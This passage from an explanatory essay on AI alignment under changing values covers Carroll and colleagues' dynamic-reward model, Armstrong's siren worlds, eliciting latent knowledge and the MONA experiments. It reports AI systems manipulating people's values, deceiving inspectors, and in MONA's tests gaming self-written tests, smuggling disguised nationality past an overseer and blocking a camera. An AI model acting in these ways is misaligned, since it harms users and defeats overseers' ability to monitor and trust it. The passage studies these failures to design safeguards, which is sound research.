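The live conversations about conflicts were part of a 20-minute survey, and participants gave their answers immediately afterwards. Someone who felt justified then might have apologised the next day, or become more stubborn after several more conversations. Sharma and colleagues think that repeated distortions could compound, but they analysed conversations one at a time and could not follow anyone long enough to find out. None of these researchers measured permanent changes in values.

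Adding up many short conversations doesn't show how many users were convinced or whether they convinced anyone else. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean about 76,000 with severe potential for false belief, but a few people might account for many of them.

Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Chatbots may have been affecting people more, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. They suggest a link to gradual disempowerment, in which teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone while producing work that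 reflects human values less and less. This is an argument about what might happen, which they do not test with their data.

A society-wide change would also make such studies harder to run. To show that chatbots endorse people's actions too readily, Cheng and colleagues compared their responses with human advice, including answers from online forums and professional columnists. If the people giving that advice had adopted the chatbots' standards, the difference between the two would shrink, and the chatbots would appear less sycophantic even if their behaviour had not changed.

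## Whose values should judge after values have changed?

An AI system that changes people's values can turn a failure into a success under the later-disapproval criterion. The result depends on whether we use people's values from before or after the change. Rigidification, which uses one fixed set of judges for every case, is one way to choose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways, using a mathematical model with examples small enough to work out by hand.

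### A reward function that can change

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of an AI system that acts over time. When the system takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the horizon. Because R never changes, it serves as a true objective.

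Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward MDP adds a variable θ, which stands for whatever in a person's mind affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including their values, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change θ as well as the state, so the transition probabilities have the form T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t). Over H steps the person passes through θ_0, …, θ_H, and the reward function for any of these could be used to score any step, just as someone at fifty can regret what they enjoyed at twenty.

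The model doesn't specify which θ to use for scoring. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ that could arise. Resolving the ambiguity requires a rule U that assigns one score to each whole course of events. They prove that anyone who has chosen U can rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function. Deciding whose values count is therefore much like choosing a true objective, and the proof doesn't show how to choose it.

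### Three steps with Bob

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's altered values | +100 | −100 |

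These scores also cover times when Bob has the other outlook. Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. After his values change, he wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one.

Suppose Bob starts with his original values and the system acts three times. If it shows him conspiracies every time, he has his original values for the first action and his altered values for the other two and at the end.

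| Values used for scoring | Show every time | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Those Bob has at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

The last row is what Carroll and colleagues call final reward, the sum of R_{θ_H} over all the steps. It formalizes the later-disapproval criterion with a single judge and one fixed date, since only Bob's view at the end counts. We can read a negative total as disapproval. Looking back, Bob gives his conversion a score of 300, so by this criterion the system has succeeded.

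Carroll and colleagues describe final reward as a carte blanche for influence, because it ignores the person's earlier evaluations. Scoring each moment by Bob's values at that moment at least subtracts 100 points for the first conspiracy. Final reward has no such penalty, so converting him scores higher even if the system acts only once. Showing him a conspiracy scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because Bob judges the action by the values it has left him with.

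The case for final reward is that people's views often improve with time. θ includes beliefs, so it changed when Liang and colleagues' shoppers learned what they had bought, and the final θ was clearly the better one to judge by. Final reward always uses the last θ, which is why it gives the right result for the shoppers but the wrong one for Bob.

Carroll and colleagues also liken final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, since raters judge an answer only after it has had a chance to influence them. They admit that the comparison stretches the idea of a preference change and depends on what counts as a step.

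### Scoring each moment by the values of that moment

Real-time reward, the middle row of the table, is appealing because the person who lives through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect pursue this objective, because they add up clicks and each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Over H steps, showing Bob conspiracies every time earns 100H − 200, and never showing them earns 10H. Never showing them earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing them every time earns more over three (100 versus 30), and the gap widens with each additional step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible θs and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans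 far enough ahead will always make the change.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this and reply that Bob gains more than he loses, but that assumes we can compare points awarded by the original Bob with points awarded by the altered one. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person originally gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and after being influenced gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences the person because the altered version gives higher scores, even though both versions prefer inaction at every step.

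Bob also cannot protect himself by reporting stronger feelings. If he changed his −100 to −1,000 to make conversion a net loss, his altered self could raise the +100 in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Keeping to the values people started with

Initial reward evaluates every step using θ_0, the person's values at the start. A system that ignores all later changes in those values seems to have no incentive to cause any. It treats Bob well if he starts with his original outlook, since doing nothing scores 30 and converting him scores −300.

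If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, however, the best policy is to show him conspiracies forever. If he somehow comes to his senses, the system will push him back towards conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, which resembles the lock-in of a whole society's values on a smaller scale. Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Asking users again from time to time what they want may not help, because a user whose views the system has preserved will ask for more of the same.

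Optimizing initial reward can also lead a system to change the values it is optimizing for. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he is a poet he will hate it. The best policy by his current values is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will then score every further step at −10. So the system does have a reason to change his values, because becoming a poet will make him hate a life he now wants.

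Another example shows how the system might do this deliberately. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. To get him to drink two, the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The result scores a perfect 0 by his initial values but −5 by his new ones, which is worse than the −1 he started with.

We can't distinguish a worthwhile sacrifice from a mistake using a rule that gives Derek's later self no weight at all. We can give that self some weight without thinking that later misery always outweighs an earlier ambition. Many people would admire Derek for sticking with his poems.

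### Keeping the system's influence out

The next three objectives are meant to remove the system's influence from the judging. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what happens to θ under a policy with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The policy influences the person if the probabilities of the paths θ might take differ between the two cases.

The natural shifts objective scores each step by the values the person would have had at that time without the system. This allows people's values to change as they grow older and wiser, without letting the system choose how. The system leaves Bob alone because he would have kept his original outlook, but it still pushes Derek into poetry because he would have kept his ambition. The objective also ties the standard to whatever would have happened anyway, which may not be very good. If someone would have stayed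 bitter for twenty years without the system, the objective scores the system's help by that bitter person's values.

Defining "doing nothing" is also a practical problem, because a recommender system has to show users something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the default, and they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Constrained real-time reward is stricter. The system may maximise the person's satisfaction from moment to moment only if it leaves the path of θ exactly as it would have been. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it allows only inaction. It would also forbid much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist, since both are supposed to change how a person thinks.

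Myopic reward instead makes the system consider only the reward for its next action, so it can't plan to give up 100 points to convert Bob in order to collect more later. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click from a user who trusts the site, then leaves that user disillusioned. A system that looked further ahead would avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A longer horizon might, however, let a system discover how to make users addicted.

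It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video service might choose each recommendation only by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, if the service repeatedly retrains its predictions on the results of its own recommendations, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

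### One privileged judge, or a veto for every possible one

Someone convinced that one θ is right can use it throughout, an approach Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. They include coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Privileged reward is fine if θ is well chosen, but the model does not determine which θ to choose. Even when θ is well chosen, satisfying it may mean changing the person who holds it, as in Derek's case.

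A system that has to learn which values to privilege may be able to manipulate the answer. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 conference paper on the pitfalls of learning a reward function while acting, warns that this can happen even when the learning process starts with a prior and updates it on evidence. Suppose the system doesn't know which of Bob's two outlooks is right, and decides to accept whatever he says after the first step. If it shows him a conspiracy first, he will endorse his altered values, and the system can reach a total of 300. If it waits, he will endorse his original values, and it can reach only 30. A system that maximizes its score will therefore convert him before asking. According to the post, part of the problem is that facts alone don't settle what people prefer, as Armstrong and Mindermann found.

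Carroll and colleagues' last objective, ParetoUD, avoids picking a judge by requiring agreement. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the system could bring about, where EU_θ is the expected total reward under θ. The system must choose one of these policies such that no other is at least as good under every θ and better under at least one. ParetoUD therefore allows influence only if no possible version of the person thinks they would have been better off without the system.

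For Bob, ParetoUD permits only inaction. Showing a conspiracy instead of doing nothing for one step lowers the score by 110 points under his original values and raises it by 200 under his altered ones. If the system shows k conspiracies over three steps, the totals are 30 − 110k and −300 + 200k. Any policy with k above zero therefore scores worse than inaction by his original values, so ParetoUD rejects it. Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself.

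Every θ that could arise under some policy has a veto, including those that the chosen policy never produces. If a system could turn Bob into any kind of fanatic, each of those possible fanatics could veto its helping him with his tax return. A more persuasive system therefore faces more vetoes. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only inaction will pass, and suggest that developers might then ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran go further and say that this kind of robustness makes alignment trivial unless it is combined with an account of how to evaluate preference change.

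ParetoUD sometimes permits more. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would agree while undecided, as a cook or as a teacher that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But agreement can still lead to an uncomfortable answer. In the water example, the system should, under the rule, make Charlie anxious enough to aim for three units, a result Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess.

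The eight objectives treat Bob, starting with his original values, and Derek as follows.

| Objective | Bob, over three steps | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | converts him | pushes him into poetry, easing off at the last step |
| Real-time reward | converts him | leaves him alone |
| Initial reward | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
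| Constrained real-time | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | depends on the chosen θ | depends on the chosen θ |
| ParetoUD | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

### Identical numbers, different answers

Carroll and colleagues use the case of Diana to show that the original values should not always win, as Bob's case might suggest. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

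Diana's case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracies. Yet many people would side with the altered Diana, who is glad of the exercise, and against the altered Bob. Any rule U that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so if the right answers differ, it gets at least one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues therefore concede that even if a correct standard exists, the structure of the problem may not be enough to identify it.

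Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on how much the model leaves out. A critic can say that if two cases call for different answers, a good model would include whatever makes them different. One such difference may be that Bob now has false beliefs and Diana, as far as we know, does not. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring every step by what the person would think with correct beliefs, which would address much of what troubles us about Bob. But correcting Diana's beliefs wouldn't settle whether she is entitled to be left in peace. Their practical reply to the critic is that designers cannot list every morally relevant fact in advance for a system that works in open-ended settings.

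These examples are all invented, and some of their results depend on the numbers chosen. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every θ and how it changes. Even a system that knows exactly what each version of Bob wants doesn't know which version to serve, and without that knowledge the problem would be worse. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone who is changing.

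### Legitimate and illegitimate change

A natural way to separate Bob from Diana is to look at how their values changed as well as what they changed to. Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable. The post is part of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. The sequence's other premises are that some value changes seem problematic while others don't, and that AI systems can increasingly affect which changes happen. Its core claim is that AI systems must neither cause value changes illegitimately nor prevent legitimate ones.

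The two halves of Ammann's claim match two of the failures above. Maximising final reward causes illegitimate change, as with Bob, and maximising initial reward prevents legitimate change, as with the therapy chatbot. Anyone who worries only about manipulation will tend to favour rules that keep people as they are, but that is also a failure under the second half of the claim.

The first premise has a good deal of support. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, and that values differ between generations in ways linked to economic security. A commenter on Ammann's post suggested polling people at various ages to settle whether their values change. Such a poll could show that sixty-year-olds and twenty-year-olds disagree, but not which of them to believe.

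Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. An election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins, and a person might likewise reach worse values by a process that nobody has grounds to complain about. Her preliminary account ties legitimacy to self-determination. On that account, Bob's change of values would be illegitimate if the system converted him against his wishes, but an education he chose for himself could be legitimate.

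The account is harder to apply when a person's self-determination at one time conflicts with their self-determination at another. Someone might sign a contract that stops them from doing something they know they will want to do in ten years. They are exercising control over their life both when they sign it and when they later try to get out of it. Ammann accepts that self-determination doesn't settle everything and presents the account as something to test and build on.

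*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines the same problem in people's moral judgements, which can change from one occasion to the next. Some changes may be authentic revisions of a person's moral reasoning, which an AI system should ideally follow. In other cases the person may not have thought through all the information, and ignoring the change might be better. The paper concludes that developers need to understand what drives a change before deciding whether to count it. Two identical records of changed answers can therefore need different treatment, as Bob's and Diana's identical tables do.

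Kanwal and Tran's model is the most direct formal successor to the dynamic-reward MDP. It separates a person's beliefs, b_t, from their preferences, θ_t, so a designer can treat Bob's false beliefs differently from Diana's new taste for exercise. It also separates what the system does, a_t, from how designers let it present information and ask for input, m_t. Preferences are divided into layers, from short-term wants through goals and identity to abstract values.

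Kanwal and Tran also use the layers to test what they call inner coherence. D_coh measures how far a person's layers disagree about what to do at a given moment. A policy is admissible only if the total disagreement over time, Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t), stays below a tolerance, where γ can reduce the weight of later conflicts and s_t here covers the person's circumstances and beliefs. Taking a job to support one's family would score badly if the job left no time to see them. This test could catch a chatbot that feeds a user's cravings against their own commitments. It would do little to detect a conversion so thorough that every layer changed together. Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement, which looks back from the final preferences, would also miss such a conversion.

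Kanwal and Tran's remaining proposal is to limit how far a system may shift preferences. Any limit strict enough to protect Bob in the original example would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, since the system changes both of them by the same amount. A designer would have to use the extra variables, such as beliefs, to tell them apart. Kanwal and Tran call influence natural and unavoidable, and want developers to govern it. They don't claim it is bad in itself. Their constraints restrict the pursuit of R*, the person's true experienced well-being over the whole course of events, which the system can only estimate. The model therefore still contains a true objective, and the constraints are meant to limit the damage when the system pursues a poor estimate of it.

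*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI system has over what people come to want, the less their choices show about their welfare, and the stronger the other safeguards should be. The safeguards it lists are reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility, ways to contest what the system does, and independent measures of well-being. This is sensible as a rule about evidence, but a system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they endorse on reflection, so the independent measures matter more.

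### A step with no judge

The dynamic-reward MDP assigns a θ to every step. Each θ represents a person's state of mind and has a reward function that can score anything that happens. The model can represent Bob as appalled, converted or indifferent, but not as absent. It therefore covers replacement but would need an addition to cover removal.

Suppose a third action kills Bob, after which θ is ∅ ("no judge") at every step. Someone then has to decide what R_∅ is. Let it be a constant r per step. Suppose also that Bob's original values assign −1,000 to the step in which he dies and to each later step.

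Under final reward, if the system kills Bob at the first of three steps, then θ_3 = ∅ and the total is 3r, which leaves out his own −1,000. If r is 0, killing him scores lower than inaction, which earns 30, but higher than any policy that he would survive and score negatively in hindsight. If r is above 10, killing him scores higher than inaction too. If r is −1,000, the killing scores as a disaster, as it should. Nothing else in the example changes, so r alone decides how the killing compares with its alternatives, as it did in the earlier section on assigning a number to silence.

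Real-time reward does a little better, because Bob is still alive to score the step that kills him. The total over H steps is −1,000 + (H − 1)r. But if r is 0 and every available policy leaves a person dissatisfied at −10 per step, as Derek is with poetry, a life of more than 100 steps scores below −1,000, and a system that plans that far ahead will choose to kill them. If r is above 10, killing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone at 10 per step once H is large enough, however much he minds dying.

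Ending the calculation when Bob dies doesn't avoid the choice of r for real-time reward, because it is the same as setting r to 0. For final reward, it means that everything is judged by the last θ Bob had while alive. A system could then change Bob's θ in its favor before killing him, much like the system that spent forty years persuading 90 judges to make way for machines.

Initial reward doesn't need r because it uses Bob's original values for all three steps, including those when he is dead, and gives a total of −3,000. Privileged reward works the same way if the chosen θ assigns a reward to an empty world. Natural shifts uses the values Bob would have had if the system had done nothing, so r matters only if he might have died anyway. The constrained objective rules out killing Bob because killing him changes the path of θ.

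ParetoUD also gives the right result. If r is constant, the absent judge ∅ is indifferent between all policies and never vetoes any, while the original Bob vetoes his own death. The value of the constant does not matter here, because the rule never adds one judge's score to another's.

So final and real-time reward depend most on r, since they score outcomes by the person's values after the system has influenced them. Using Bob's original values avoids the problem because he can condemn an empty world without living in it. But he then judges that world as an onlooker, and his original values would have the same authority if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist.

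## Can the outcome be judged before it happens?

Several proposals would have an onlooker judge an outcome in advance, as Bob could with his original values. Someone predicts what a plan will lead to, and a person the plan has not yet affected accepts or rejects it. Removing or replacing the judge later cannot change that verdict, but the judge has only a prediction to go on.

### The Last Judge

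Coherent extrapolated volition, one of the options for privileged reward, already applies the later-disapproval criterion in advance by using predicted regret. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. We can predict that Fred will look back and wish he had chosen B, so handing him A does not help him. Yudkowsky wants an AI system to treat humanity in the same way, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

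It is harder to predict how people will judge a plan in hindsight when the plan also shapes those people. Yudkowsky noticed that the system's output would be one of the main influences on the future it was predicting, and he was still working out how to keep the calculation from becoming circular. In some cases every option leads to regret. His example is a person who would not want a banana if you gave them one and would complain if you didn't.

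He also asks what would happen if the system worked as designed but the design was wrong. The programmers could look at the predicted outcome before committing to it, or appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at it and answer only yes or no.

Anyone suitable to be the Judge would reject policy C if the prediction showed everyone dead. Yudkowsky worries more about a Judge who rejects a good future. He imagines showing Americans in 1800 the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might question abolition if it led there. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us in the same way. A Judge might see parents weeping over infants who had grown into something other than human adults, along with sophisticated moral arguments for allowing it. The Judge would have to decide whether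 this was moral progress or a catastrophe without having lived through any of the changes that led to it.

The one-bit limit is meant to stop the Judge from designing the future. Yudkowsky would give the programmers an off switch but no way to steer the outcome, since steering would amount to taking over the world. After a veto, they could try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants. He would allow at least three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Picking a favourite from sixteen would be 4 bits, and he thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

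He claims that saying no before the system irrevocably starts leaves humanity no worse off, but that depends on what everyone else is doing. His system is also meant to stop if it can't find a coherent answer, and *SIAI CV critique*, a response to his proposal, asks how stopping would prevent others from building superintelligent minds by different methods. The same question applies to a veto. Suppose a plan carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and abandoning it would let rivals go ahead with plans that carry a 50 per cent risk. A Judge who sees only the first plan will probably reject it, although it is the safer choice. To decide well, the Judge would also need a prediction of what would happen after a veto.

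Yudkowsky did not settle whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and he said that setting one up safely would not be trivial.

### Futures that mislead the judge

People judging a future before it happens can approve a terrible one. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) imagines an evil superintelligent AI that must design possible futures, show them to people, and honestly carry out any they approve. It can do harm only through its choice of what to show. So it designs a "siren world", which seems irresistible to anyone inspecting it but hides enormous suffering in details too complex for them to examine.

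Armstrong then argues that the danger doesn't depend on an evil system. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures will eventually find them, whoever is searching and for whatever reason. He also describes a milder danger, the marketing world, which is selected for whatever impresses the inspector and need not conceal anything evil. To show why this selects against good worlds, he compares happy people, left to live as they like, with puppets. The puppets will do better on any test of happiness an outside observer uses, because their controller can make them do exactly what the test rewards, while really happy people don't spend all their time demonstrating their happiness.

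Approval in advance is therefore also a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it. Humans could even be extinct in a siren world, if the figures the inspector sees in its crowded streets are machines.

How much this matters depends on the number of possible futures searched and the rule for choosing one. Suppose one in a million is good, and the Judge would rate each good one 90 out of 100. One in a trillion is a siren world, which the Judge would rate 100. The rest are visibly bad.

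| Rule for choosing | Chance of finding an acceptable-looking future | Chance of choosing a siren world |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated of 10 million random futures | over 99.99% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Highest-rated of 10 trillion random futures | practically certain | over 99.99% |
| First future rated 90 or more | certain if the search continues | about 1 in a million |

The Judge is the same in all three cases. A larger search for the highest-rated future does worse because it is more likely to find a siren world, and a single siren world outranks every good future. Accepting the first satisfactory future avoids this because good futures are a million times more common than siren worlds.

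Armstrong recommends limited searches for this reason. He prefers the rule in the last row, which a commenter suggested, to his own idea of taking the best of a fixed number of random worlds. He also suggests searching only futures that depend on a few realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give 2²⁵ futures, about 33.6 million, and he thinks a set that small probably wouldn't include a marketing world. But the choices must not involve switching on a system that is trying to impress the inspector, because its proposals would be nothing like random draws. Limited search also assumes that good futures are much more common than misleading ones. If the two were equally common among futures that pass inspection, the first one to pass would be a siren half the time.

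One commenter objected that nobody could simulate whole universes, so nobody would encounter a siren. The commenter thought a hostile system was more likely to present itself as friendly and persuade people to accept their own extinction quietly. Armstrong answered that the problem can arise without an exhaustive search. People might ask a system to simulate the consequences of its own choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it, which is much the same as his original story. The commenter's scenario is therefore better read as a more practical way to encounter a siren than as a rebuttal.

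The same commenter asked why anyone who trusted the system to answer questions wouldn't just ask it to explain what "good" means. Armstrong took this as another reason not to rely on a constrained system that doesn't share our aims. They also discussed whether the problem was overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its data. Armstrong thought the problem was closely similar but that "overfitting" was the wrong term, because the search may perfectly fit the wrong target, which is the inspector's approval.

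Yudkowsky's Judge is less exposed to this problem than a judge who ranks futures. The extrapolation is supposed to be designed to find what humanity wants, not to please the Judge, and the Judge sees only one result or at most a few. Each extra attempt weakens this protection, especially if the programmers use the previous rejection to work out what the Judge would like to see.

### Handing the decision to later people

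A judge would be harder to mislead if they could find out what was really happening when a predicted outcome looked good. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage will look perfect. The system may have information that the diamond is gone, since that affects its predictions. The difficulty is training it to report that information, because the training might instead teach it to say what a person watching the footage would believe. Both kinds of answer look correct whenever that person is right. When the paper was written, every method they had considered failed in some imaginable case.

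If they could solve the problem for questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, the judges could ask whether the people on camera are alive or have been replaced by machines. That would let the judges detect the siren world of mechanical crowds, but it would not tell them whether an unfamiliar civilisation ten thousand years from now was good, because they may lack the concepts to ask.

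Christiano, Cotra and Xu would leave that question to later people, through a chain of delegates. A person today considers what could happen to them over the next 24 hours under each available plan, and chooses whom they would most trust to decide next. Usually this will be tomorrow's version of themselves, fed and safe, but they can choose someone else if they are about to die or know someone wiser. That delegate chooses the next, and so on for a long time. The AI system predicts what each delegate would say, without waiting for them to exist, and takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like.

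This is an example of indirect normativity, which specifies how to find out what is good without saying what is good. It keeps some of the benefits of hindsight, because the final delegate could understand things that nobody understands today. But the AI system only predicts the delegates' judgements, so the verdict is still hypothetical, and its accuracy depends on how well the system predicts them.

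The proposal rests on four stated conditions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI system carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and meanwhile provide only the basics by today's moral standards. Providing these must be compatible with gaining resources.
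- The system can do basic reasoning about what people want and what later people will say.
- The people taking part are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about their situation.

None of these conditions requires the later people's values to be uncorrupted. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want the AI system to keep people safe and give them space to become wiser. They acknowledge that someone could look healthy for 24 hours after a conversation, an advertisement or an exotic virus had begun to change their values, and that the person's answers to simple questions would not reveal the change.

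Small risks could also add up. Suppose each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a harmful change that nobody later corrects. Over ten years, or about 3,650 handovers, the chance of at least one such change is about 31 per cent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since we all trust our future selves to make decisions and hope the process leads somewhere good. That is a fair reply about accidental changes, but it is less reassuring about deliberate ones, because an AI system that gets credit for pleasing the final delegate has an incentive to steer the chain towards someone easy to please.

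Christiano, Cotra and Xu's first protection is to have people in one possible future judge a different one, using the system's honest answers about what happens there. If a plan would turn all 100 of our judges into contented fanatics, people in a future without that plan decide whether it is acceptable, so converting the 100 doesn't help the plan get approved. People in another possible future can also judge one in which humans are extinct. This requires the system to give sensible answers about futures that will never happen, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu are unsure whether that is reasonable to ask. The judges may also have different preferences from everyone in the future they evaluate.

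A second protection deals with influence that nobody can detect. In one example, you watch a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later you devote yourself to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. But today you would have been equally happy to watch any of a hundred other advertisements, and nearly all the versions of you who watched those think a future full of paperclips would be bad. If we average the judgments of versions whose situations look equally good today, the others outweigh the convert, and nobody has to work out how the advertisement worked.

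The average can also be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine that small changes to the air slowly drive people mad. If an AI system considers many possible mixtures of gases, most versions of you will go mad, and the sane version breathing ordinary air will look like the exception. They would therefore give more weight to conditions close to those in which people evolved. That seems sensible for air, but it is harder to say which schools, religions or political systems count as normal conditions for forming values. They describe the whole idea as their best guess and say it needs much more work.

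Getting the system to report what it knows might not be enough, even in the diamond example. *Is ELK enough?* looks at cases where the diamond's position is clear and the plan contains all the information needed to work it out. Some reasonable designs for the predictor would still answer that the diamond was in the vault, regardless of where it was, so an honest report of the prediction could be wrong.

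### Approving actions instead of outcomes

Judges could avoid comparing whole futures by approving or rejecting the system's next action. Christiano proposed this in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it for a long time, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur doesn't choose actions for the approval they will bring later, so he gains nothing by changing what Hugh will think next year.

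*How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes a similar aim at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work on eliciting knowledge. ARC hopes to train AI systems according to how much people like the actions they propose. When overseers know everything the system knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the system knows more, it would have to tell the overseers what they are missing before they could judge the action.

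In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval of actions into a training method and tested it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step t with its immediate and later rewards, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where γ is a discount of at most 1. MONA credits it only with r_t + A_t, where A_t is the overseer's approval of the action, based on what the overseer expects it to lead to. The system is short-sighted, as under the myopic reward of Carroll and colleagues, but the overseer can look ahead and give clickbait a low score.

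Suppose a system can cover a camera, which earns nothing, and then collect 2 points for something the camera would have prevented. Behaving properly earns 1 point. If later rewards are discounted only slightly, ordinary training will reward covering the camera because of the 2 points that follow. Under MONA, those points don't count towards covering the camera. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they see no reason to approve of doing so.

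Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for software and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its code got worse by an independent standard. Under MONA, approval of the tests depended on their own merits, and the model did not learn to make them easy.

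In the second setting, a language model assessed loan applications in two steps. The decisions it learned from were biased against foreign applicants, and the overseer penalised it for openly using nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality in the first step, in a disguised form that it could use in the second. MONA removed the incentive to do this, because it didn't reward the first step for making the second more successful.

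The third was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view so it could push in more, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

These experiments support the claim that MONA can prevent multi-step tricks, even when the overseer can't detect them. The settings were simple, and the researchers built each one to contain a particular trick. MONA doesn't protect against a single action that misleads the overseer, such as a persuasive but false report. It can also lose good plans, because overseers give little approval to actions whose benefits they don't foresee. If overseers waited to see the results before approving, they would recover those plans, but the system would again have a reason to manipulate the results they saw.

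Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. The 100 owners whose AI systems together left everyone worse off would each have approved everything their own system did. To object to any one system, an overseer would have to consider the combined effect of all of them.

### Forecasting what nobody can check

All these judges depend on forecasts, and forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. Researchers often score a forecast of probability p with the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe.

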